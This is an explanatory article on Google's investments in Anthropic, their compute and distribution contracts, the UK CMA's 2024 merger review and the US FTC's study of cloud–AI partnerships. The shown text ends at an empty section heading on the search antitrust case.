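# Google's investment in Anthropic and how regulators have treated it

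## What Google invested and what Anthropic buys from Google

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Google, the main subsidiary of Alphabet, develops the competing Gemini models. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and owned a little over 13 percent of the company when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Claude to its own business customers. Competition authorities in the United Kingdom and the United States have examined these ties, and the US Justice Department at one point tried to make Google sell its Anthropic shares.

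The relationship grew out of the cost of AI development. Developers need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity on which they train and run their models, and they have to order it long before customers pay for the results. Between January and June 2025, Anthropic spent roughly two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it earned, according to its prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before it sells shares to the public (as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner, 2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue grew to $16.3 billion, and those costs took 55 percent of it. The proportion rose to about 58 percent in the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion against revenue of $17.0 billion (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean, 2026).

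Much of the outside money has come from cloud providers, companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft that rent out compute and sell software over the internet. A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer can profit if the shares gain value and also earn revenue when the developer rents its data centres. Google also has its own chip to promote, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most AI developers rely on graphics processors from Nvidia, and the TPU is one of the few alternatives available in very large numbers. Moving a model from one kind of chip to another takes engineering work. Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier by using several. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) lists the chips it uses as TPUs, Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, and Amazon's Trainium chips.

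Google has invested in Anthropic through non-voting shares and convertible notes. Non-voting shares carry a claim on a company's value but no vote in its decisions. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions, often at a price set in the contract. For example, the holder of a $100 million note with a conversion price of $5 can take 20 million shares, worth $1.66 billion if the stock sold at $83. The holder owns no shares until the note converts, so an investor can lend a company more money without raising its percentage stake.

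### The investments up to mid-2026

| Date | Agreement or payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Earliest side letter, by the UK regulator's dating | – |
| Early 2023 | First investment | $300 million or $550 million, depending on the report |
| October 2023 | Commitment to invest in stages | Up to $2 billion |
| January 2025 | Further investment | $1 billion or more |
| September 2025 (planned) | Convertible note agreed in 2023 | $750 million |
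| April 2026 | Immediate cash investment | $10 billion |
| April 2026 | Further commitment, subject to milestones | Up to $30 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Fall in Alphabet's remaining commitment | $10 billion |
| November 2026 | Non-voting shares bought at the listing | About $10 billion |

A side letter is a contract that gives one investor terms beyond those in the main investment agreement. The October 2022 letter therefore shows that the relationship began before ChatGPT launched and before the press knew of any investment.

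The two figures for early 2023, $300 million and $550 million, probably differ because of timing. Google took part in a further Anthropic funding round in May 2023, and a total from later in the year would include that money. The "more than $3 billion" that The New York Times reported in March 2025 is consistent with both figures. With the October 2023 commitment and the January 2025 investment added, the total is $3.3 billion using the lower figure and $3.55 billion using the higher one.

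*Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025), a Times article based on filings Anthropic had made in a US antitrust case against Google, reported that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 percent. The public had known that Google had invested heavily, but not the size of its stake, as Data Center Dynamics noted. Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer rights, but it did have consultation rights, a contractual right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The filings also showed a $750 million convertible note due that September. The companies had agreed on the note in 2023, so it may have been part of that year's $2 billion commitment, and adding up every announced sum could count it twice.

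Google's April 2026 commitment was more than ten times as large as all its earlier commitments to Anthropic combined. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The first payment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the same as its valuation in the February funding round before counting the money raised in that round. By early June, Fortune (2026) was citing a valuation of $965 billion from Anthropic's latest round, more than two and a half times the valuation at which Google had invested.

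According to Zinner's account of Anthropic's October prospectus, Google had bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March, and Anthropic could ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Preferred shares rank ahead of common stock if the company is sold or wound up. Access to the $20 billion depended on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google could defer the money tied to the revenue targets, which Anthropic said it had historically exceeded. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

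Alphabet's filings are less informative than Anthropic's because they do not name Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings in *Adding it Up* and found that Alphabet refers only to a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company". That commitment was $30 billion at the end of March. In *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg report, 董 infers that Google paid in about $10 billion during the second quarter.

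It is unclear whether this was the $10 billion that Google had promised to pay at once or a second payment of the same size. A second payment seems more likely. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Google's investment before the listing at about $23 billion. Google's investment from before 2026 plus one $10 billion payment would total only about $14 billion, while two payments would bring the total close to Lichtenberg's figure. Two payments would also leave $20 billion of the $40 billion unpaid, which matches the amount still outstanding in June.

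Alphabet valued all its investments in private companies at $124.3 billion on June 30, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic made up most of that. According to later disclosures, Google held about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares just before it bought more at the listing, and investors in the May and June round had paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. If Google held the same number of shares in June, its stake was worth roughly $97 billion at that price.

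### The purchase at the listing

Google's agreement with Anthropic gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public, and Google used it in full. It bought the shares in a private placement, a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 313,253,007 shares this way for about $26.0 billion. The other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, and all seven paid $83 a share, the same price as the public.

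The buyers received Class N shares, Anthropic's non-voting common stock, which it issues mainly to strategic business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before pricing, Class N shares have the same rights as the voting Class A shares except on voting and conversion. They generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party, which would give the new owner of Google's shares voting rights that Google lacks.

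Google had agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion, so the number of shares it received depended on the price. Three days before the placement closed, Anthropic was still estimating a price between $70 and $78. Its projections used the midpoint, $74, at which Google would have received 135,135,135 shares. At the final price of $83, Google received about 120.5 million shares, about 14.7 million fewer.

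| | Projection of November 17 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $74 (assumed) | $83 |
| Google's purchase | About 135.1 million shares | About 120.5 million shares |
| Class A shares sold by Anthropic, before the underwriters' option | 801.4 million | 956.4 million |
| Google's stake after the listing | 13.7 percent | 13.4 percent |

Many reports from the week of the listing, including EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), give Google's projected stake of 13.7 percent. The final prospectus lowered the figure to 13.4 percent because Google had bought fewer shares than projected and Anthropic (2026) had enlarged the public offering when it set the price, which diluted every existing holder. Google's stake after closing was slightly lower still. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that the 13.4 percent figure excludes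 the extra shares that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, had an option to buy. They bought all 147 million, which works out to a stake of about 13.3 percent for Google.

According to Lichtenberg, Google holds 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offer price, and has invested roughly $33 billion in total. The stake consists of the placement shares and stock from Google's earlier preferred shares and notes. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google had converted the notes.

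The $10 billion counted toward the $40 billion commitment from April. Under the option, every dollar Google spent on placement shares reduced what Anthropic could request later, so the remaining commitment fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic benefited by getting the money immediately, without first having to meet the revenue and compute conditions.

Under the purchase agreement, if the full purchase had taken Google over a contractual ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a rollover note, a loan in place of the shares it could not take. EconoTimes describes this mechanism but does not give the threshold, which is very probably the 15 percent cap in the court documents. Reports on the 2026 prospectus give that cap more exactly as 14.99 percent. Zinner describes the same arrangement for the cap, with any amount that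 cannot become shares staying in interest-free notes.

Google's 13.4 percent stake was below the 14.99 percent threshold, so the threshold had no effect. Google's 1.77 billion shares imply a total of about 13.2 billion, and 14.99 percent of that would be about 1.98 billion, so Google could have held some 200 million more shares without exceeding the threshold. If Anthropic drew the remaining $10 billion and Google took shares for it at $83 each, the stake would still be about 14 percent.

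Earlier accounts described the cap on Google's stake as firm, and Fortune called the stake "hard-capped". The 2026 terms are looser because, according to Zinner, Google can waive the cap. Doing so would still not give Google a vote, because any additional shares would also be non-voting.

### Compute and distribution

The commercial relationship began at the same time as the investment. In February 2023 Anthropic named Google Cloud its preferred cloud provider, and Google agreed to build clusters of TPUs and graphics processors for it. Since March 2024 Google has also offered Claude models alongside Gemini on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses that build software on AI models. A company with a Google Cloud account can use Claude there without a separate contract with Anthropic.

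Google bills these customers, collects the money and passes it on to Anthropic after deducting a fee. Amazon and Microsoft run similar marketplaces. EconoTimes, citing the prospectus, reports that the cloud marketplaces together brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 they accounted for about 44 percent, or some $14.6 billion of $33.2 billion in revenue. These figures combine the cloud providers, so they do not show how much revenue came through Google alone.

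In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPU chips, in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Besides supplying chips, Google has supported this growth by guaranteeing rent on a data centre. In December 2025 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease, worth about $7 billion, at a site in Louisiana to Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds capacity for Anthropic. Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. Such a guarantee helps a developer borrow the large sums it needs for construction, because lenders are more willing to rely on Google's promise to pay than on a young company's.

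The largest contract dates from March 2026, the same month as the agreement behind Google's new investment. Anthropic promised to spend a minimum amount on Google's cloud between April 2026 and July 2033. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and $121.3 billion in the November version, after further amendments to the contract. Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage" and must pay any shortfall, with certain adjustments and exceptions. It can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Sean points out that Google has to build and hand over the capacity before the revenue arrives.

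The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over the term. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this equals about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. It is about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The total minimum is more than three and a half times the roughly $33 billion that Google has invested. This is why the two companies often come up in discussions of circular spending, in which an investor's money returns to it as payment for its services.

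An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner does not treat the prospectus as correcting that figure, because nothing in the prospectus shows that the two numbers cover the same agreements.

Anthropic has ordered more TPUs under agreements with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design them. In its May 2026 funding announcement, which the Singaporean investor GIC (2026) also published, Anthropic said the agreements were for five gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity. The investment firm InterCapital lists only about 3.5 gigawatts, for 2027 to 2031, and gives no price. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to the agreements' total size, although the two figures may differ because they cover separate stages of the same project.

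According to its prospectus, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for part of the later capacity, TPU compute that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. This is in addition to the $121.3 billion minimum, and it will be split among several providers, including Google. The total will depend on the amount delivered, the pricing and how the chips are deployed, and Anthropic does not include it in its table of contractual commitments.

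Broadcom also finances Anthropic's lease of Broadcom equipment. Rijo describes an agreement, effective March 31, 2026, under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for leased chips. Anthropic receives no cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. This financing is separate from Google's $40 billion, but it helps Anthropic take on large amounts of hardware before it has the revenue to pay for it.

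Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. It has invested about $18 billion and holds 14.6 percent in non-voting shares after the listing, a stake that could reach 23.6 percent if it converted all its remaining notes. Anthropic has committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and in its May announcement it still called Amazon's cloud business its primary cloud provider and training partner.

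## The UK merger review of 2024

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, turned to Google's investment as a result of examining Amazon's deal with Anthropic. During that examination, on April 18, 2024, it learned of the October 2022 side letter that gave Google its consultation rights. According to the CMA's published decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google and Anthropic signed an updated version of the letter in August 2024, when the CMA was already asking them questions.

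The CMA wrote to Google in June and invited public comments between July 30 and August 13. It opened the formal inquiry on October 24 and closed it on November 19, according to the timetable in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). It had done much of the work before the formal inquiry, since the decision relies heavily on answers the two companies supplied from May onward. The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired enough influence over Anthropic for UK merger law to apply.

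### The legal test

The Enterprise Act 2002 allows the CMA to review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. The deal must also be large enough, which in 2024 meant that either the target company had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Refining the UK competition regime* that the companies must overlap in that product or service, and that the CMA can measure their share by whatever criteria it considers appropriate.

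The CMA also has only four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts became public, whichever is later. It considers whether the deal harms competition only if the deal meets all these conditions.

Under UK merger law, an investor can have control of a company without holding a majority of the votes. The highest level of control is a controlling interest, followed by de facto control, which is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice. Material influence is the lowest level that can bring a deal under merger law. An investor has material influence if it can materially affect how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals.

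Material influence usually comes from voting rights. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) states that a holding of 25 percent or more generally qualifies, and that a smaller one can qualify if the investor also has, for example, a board seat. A shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block a UK company's special resolutions, which need a 75 percent majority.

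A stake without votes can still amount to material influence because the CMA considers the whole relationship and how it works commercially. The test is what the investor is able to do, whether or not it has done it. For example, a lender might threaten to withdraw a loan if the company pursues a policy the lender dislikes. A company might also drop a plan because it expects conflict with an important investor, even if the investor has done nothing.

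The CMA had applied this reasoning to AI in May 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral did not qualify for review. It explained that a contract for compute or distribution can create material influence if it makes the developer dependent on the other company.

The same month, a coalition of civil society groups made a similar argument about Amazon and Anthropic in a submission that ARTICLE 19 published as *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The groups pointed to Amazon's $4 billion investment, its role as Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic's apparent obligation to train models on Amazon's chips. They argued that a contract can be exclusive in practice, whatever its terms, if switching suppliers costs too much. They wanted the CMA to investigate such partnerships and unwind any that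 reduced competition.

### The evidence on Google's influence

Google had no shareholder votes or board seat, and its convertible notes could turn only into more non-voting shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, and Anthropic also told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees worked or had worked at Google.

That made the side letter more important. The CMA accepted that consultation rights could, in principle, help an investor shape a company's commercial policy, but thought this unlikely in Google's case because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests would not necessarily match Google's. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. The public version omits the other investors' names, but Amazon is almost certainly one of them, because the CMA's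 *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's consultation rights in nearly identical terms.

The lack of any sign of deference is the stronger of these two arguments. Amazon and Google are competitors, but both rent compute to Anthropic, resell Claude and develop their own models, so they might well give the same advice on some questions, such as whether Anthropic should build its own data centres. The CMA also completely redacted at least two other provisions of the side letter, so outsiders cannot tell how much they added to Google's position.

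An investor can have more influence than its stake alone gives it if managers or other shareholders defer to its knowledge of the industry. The CMA acknowledged that Google was strong throughout the AI supply chain. But Amazon also had considerable expertise, and most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical expertise. The companies' internal documents did not suggest that Anthropic or its shareholders had given Google's opinions particular weight in strategic decisions.

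The CMA then considered whether Anthropic depended on Google for compute, distribution or money. It found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts so that it would not depend on a single supplier. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023. Customers could get Claude from Anthropic itself, through Amazon's Bedrock platform or through Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic had also continued to raise money from a range of investors. None of its compute, distribution or funding agreements with Google required Google's consent to a course of action.

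The compute figures were nearly a year old by the time of the decision. They also covered a year in which Anthropic's partnership with Amazon began only in September.

The law firm Weil, comparing the CMA's AI cases, particularly stresses that Google's compute and distribution contracts were not exclusive. The CMA wrote that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence, and it used the internal documents to settle the matter. These showed significant contact between the companies, most of it technical and related to carrying out the agreements. The legal test is whether Google could have steered Anthropic. The documents are good evidence that it was not doing so at the time, but weaker evidence that it could not have.

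To continue its review at this stage, the CMA only had to believe that a merger situation "may" exist. It concluded that the evidence did not support that belief.

Anthropic welcomed the outcome, and a spokesperson quoted by the East Anglian Daily Times described Anthropic as "an independent company". Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, wrote on LinkedIn that the decision gave businesses and their investors greater clarity, as Computer Weekly reported.

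### What the decision left open

The partnership failed the turnover test because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The CMA also considered whether the companies might meet the share-of-supply test, partly because they offered two of the world's leading AI models. It reached no conclusion, and did not need to, because it had already ruled out material influence.

In September 2024, the CMA cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because it met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test. Unlike in the Google case, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although it considered that Amazon's consultation rights and its compute and distribution contracts could contribute to such a finding. The decision is therefore not evidence that rights like Google's are harmless.

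The CMA did not assess harm to competition in Google's case either. It noted that Google was Anthropic's competitor, supplier and distributor, but did not examine whether Google might use these positions to weaken Anthropic or disadvantage other developers.

Much of the evidence is also missing from the public version, because the CMA redacted the size of Google's stake, the amounts Google had invested and the share of Anthropic's compute that Google supplied.

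The CMA said that it had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form". The decision therefore does not prevent the CMA from examining later agreements that change the relationship.

### The comparison with Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft, like Google, had no seat on the board of the AI developer it funded. Yet the CMA concluded in its March 5, 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation.

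| | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Non-voting shares and convertible notes, alongside other large investors | More than $13 billion, the most of any investor |
| Board | No right to appoint a director | No right to appoint a director; a non-voting observer from December 2023 to July 2024 |
| Compute | Non-exclusive; Amazon was the primary provider in 2023 | Exclusive supply by Microsoft, partly relaxed in January 2025 |
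| Technology | Non-exclusive distribution of Claude | Exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions |
| Internal documents | Mostly technical contact | Examples of Microsoft influencing commercial policy |
| Finding | No material influence | A high degree of material influence, but not de facto control |

The main difference was that OpenAI had depended on Microsoft for compute, while Anthropic already had a second large supplier. OpenAI had needed Microsoft's agreement to get compute elsewhere, and the CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

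In the CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft could materially influence it, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The published Google decision contains no such complaint from Anthropic.

The CMA had opened the OpenAI case after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. It investigated whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control. It decided that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not directed events. OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and gained more freedom to buy compute from other suppliers, so Microsoft could not determine its policy.

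The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence but could not review the partnership, because Microsoft had acquired that influence in 2019 and the deadline for acting on it had long passed. An investor that gains influence gradually can therefore escape review if the regulator does not act on the step that takes it over the threshold.

The Microsoft-OpenAI inquiry took 15 months, which Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* attributes partly to the volume of internal documents and to changes in the partnership during that time. Critics saw political pressure in the result. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove said the CMA had been "defanged" and cited the government's call for regulators to help stimulate growth. Bamford cautioned in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* that the decision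 was not "a clean bill of health" on competition. The same caution applies to Google and Anthropic, since the CMA did not examine the effects on competition in that case either.

### Changes since the decision

Parliament has since changed the size tests, raising the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million and adding a "hybrid" test, both from January 2025. The hybrid test covers deals in which one company has at least a 33 percent share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a connection to the UK. The two companies' activities do not have to overlap. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) confirms the current levels of 25 percent for the ordinary share-of-supply test and 33 percent for the hybrid one.

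Google and Anthropic would be unlikely to avoid a new review on grounds of size. Google's share of internet searches in the UK is far above 33 percent. Anthropic's UK turnover has probably passed the £100 million threshold as well, since that amount is less than half a percent of its worldwide revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether Google has material influence over Anthropic.

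The CMA revised its guidance on material influence in October 2025, within the existing law. On January 20, 2026, the government proposed new legislation in *Refining our competition regime*. It would replace the open-ended assessment with a closed list of factors, which Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* describes as narrowing the test. But Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* notes that the proposed lists are still broad and leave the CMA significant discretion. For an investor like Google, with no votes or board seat, the effect would depend on how the final list treats supply contracts and financial dependence.

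The CMA supported most of the proposed reforms. The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 13, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* took this as confirmation that the government intended to proceed. But at the end of October 2026, the government was still analysing the responses to its consultation.

It is unclear whether the CMA has examined the 2026 agreements between Google and Anthropic, which changed some of the facts it relied on in its 2024 review. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon, and it has little freedom to leave the Google contract. But it still buys compute from several providers, and Google's new shares carry no votes. For the shares Google bought in November 2026, the four-month deadline would fall in about March 2027. To act before then, the CMA would have to find that the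 purchase, or the agreements around it, had given Google a level of influence that it did not have before.

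## The US study of AI partnerships and the attempt to make Google sell

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, gathered information about how partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers work, including Google's with Anthropic. The Justice Department, as part of a lawsuit about Google's search engine, sought a court order that would have made Google sell its Anthropic shares.

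### The FTC's powers and questions

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the FTC to order companies to answer written questions about their business and their relations with other companies, without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC may publish some of what it learns from a 6(b) study, but it has to protect trade secrets and confidential financial information. It would have to bring a separate case to block a deal, impose a fine or change a contract. But for its study, the FTC did not have to settle whether Google had material influence over Anthropic, the question that ended the UK review.

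On January 25, 2024, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It chose their three partnerships because they were the largest reported in the press. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency wanted to know whether such ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*).

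The orders required the companies to provide their agreements, including side letters, and explain the reasons for them. The companies had to describe any influence over each other's product launches, pricing and hiring, and hand over senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition. They also had to disclose anything they had given to other governments on the same subjects.

The FTC released its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on January 17, 2025. The report uses confidential information that the companies supplied until September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. The confidential information therefore predates all of Google's investments and compute contracts of 2025 and 2026.

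### The terms that FTC staff found

All three cloud providers had acquired either shares in their partner or rights to some of its profits. Press reports had described revenue-sharing agreements in each partnership, and internal documents confirmed some form of revenue sharing in more than one of them. Some companies had acknowledged in writing that the cloud provider might eventually buy the developer outright, though others were less receptive to the idea.

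At least one partnership allowed the cloud provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff found that providers varied in how they used these rights and in how much the rights could affect the developer's daily operations. Some contracts also contained exclusivity or parity terms. In one case, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first or attract customers there with a substantially better version.

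The partners also shared technology. More than one cloud provider got access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test it or use it commercially. In at least one partnership, engineers could work inside the other company, and one respondent called this the main way of passing on technical knowledge. Developers also tested the providers' AI chips and helped improve them. One provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

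In return, developers received discounts on compute, some much larger than those the providers advertised. But staff did not collect data on the discounts that other big customers negotiate privately, so they could not tell whether the developers got unusually good prices.

### Circular spending

FTC staff found circular spending in the cloud contracts, which required developers to spend a large part of their partner's investment with that partner. The staff thought cloud providers might have used this to reduce their potential losses on an investment.

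In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider pays $1 billion for shares in an AI developer, which commits to spend $800 million of the money on the provider's cloud. Supplying the service costs the provider $500 million. Once the developer has spent the $800 million, the provider has paid out $1.5 billion and received $800 million back, so if the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the provider loses $700 million instead of $1 billion. It has also reported $800 million of cloud revenue that came from its own investment.

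The $300 million difference is the provider's profit on the cloud contract. The investment produced that profit only if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere and the provider could not have rented the same capacity to someone else. In 2023, developers were waiting months for AI chips, so the provider often could have found another customer. One provider reassured itself in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure or use it for its own work.

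At least one cloud provider had said publicly that it kept investments and cloud commitments separate and had different teams negotiate them. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for the partnerships began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

The staff report, citing press reports, puts Google's investment at $2.55 billion and Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at no less than $3 billion. Under the 2026 contract, Anthropic's commitment exceeds Google's investment by far more, so circular spending accounts for a smaller share of the contract. Most of the money has to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

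### Which findings concern Google and Anthropic

Because of the confidentiality rules, FTC staff combined or anonymised most of what they took from internal documents. They named Google and Anthropic mainly where the facts were already public.

| Subject | Named for Google and Anthropic | Reported without naming the partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2.55 billion; non-voting shares | Revenue sharing; discussion of a possible takeover |
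| Cloud spending | Commitment of at least $3 billion | Links between investments and cloud commitments |
| Influence | – | Consultation rights; advance notice of decisions; parity terms |
| Information | – | Revenue trends, customer counts, model outputs, exchanges of engineers |
| Chips | Google rents out TPUs through its cloud | Joint work on chip design |

Some of the findings are anonymous, but two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so any term that staff found in "multiple" partnerships must have been in at least one of Anthropic's. This applies to access to core technology and to restrictions on sharing benefits with other cloud providers, though it does not show whether a term was in Google's contract or Amazon's. Findings about "at least one" partnership might concern only Microsoft and OpenAI. However, the CMA's decisions show that both Google and Amazon had consultation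 rights.

### The three concerns

FTC staff's first concern was that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers. A cloud provider that owns part of one developer might favor that developer over its competitors when chips are scarce. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed graphics processors for short periods. This is good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence that the partnerships caused it, because demand for AI chips exceeded supply everywhere. Staff only asked whether partnerships would concentrate the small pool of skilled engineers in a few firms.

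The study also raised concerns about how hard it is for AI developers to switch cloud providers. A developer that has committed to spend billions with one provider has less to spend elsewhere, and its software may work only on that provider's chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later. Anthropic would have less technical difficulty switching because it already runs its models on several kinds of chips. Its spending commitments are the larger obstacle, and they have become much larger since the study.

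The internal documents were most specific about the last concern, that cloud providers could use sensitive information from their partners to build competing products. One provider received weekly data on its partner's revenue. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for seeing what infrastructure AI would need.

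A cloud provider can also learn about developers without investing in them, because when it sells their models on its platform, it can see which ones customers use and how much. Google's Vertex AI offers Claude alongside Gemini, so selling the Anthropic shares would not end Google's access to that information.

Staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law. They said they could not assess the effect on competition without evidence from companies outside the study, such as smaller developers and competing cloud providers.

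### How the commissioners read the report

The five commissioners voted unanimously to let staff publish the report. In the FTC's announcement, Khan said the report showed how partnerships with big technology firms "can create lock-in", deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information. The staff had been less firm, presenting these as possible effects that needed more investigation.

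Two Republican commissioners accepted the study's account of how the partnerships worked but objected to the section on their possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, wrote that Congress and the public deserved to understand the partnerships and that the company documents had added valuable information. But he thought the study, which took less than a year and covered only five companies, was too limited to support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships. He advised readers to skip the section on the three concerns or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

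This criticism is fair for access to compute, because the effect there depends on companies that the FTC did not question. It is less convincing for sensitive information. The documents showed that cloud providers were receiving this information and that at least one planned to use it, although they did not show that this had harmed competition.

Ferguson warned against regulating AI too hastily, but he wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI markets. She suggested that a future study might look at whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

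### After the study

An FTC staff blog post published with the report listed questions for later work, including how cloud providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams, and whether they might steer customers away from their partners' models and toward their own. Both questions apply directly to Google's relationship with Anthropic.

President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC three days after the report came out. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over Google's partnership with Anthropic since then.

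In April 2025, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft to ask about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. They worried that such partnerships could discourage competition and get around antitrust law. Individual senators cannot compel a company to answer, so the letters had less legal force than the FTC's orders.

### Why a search case reached AI investments

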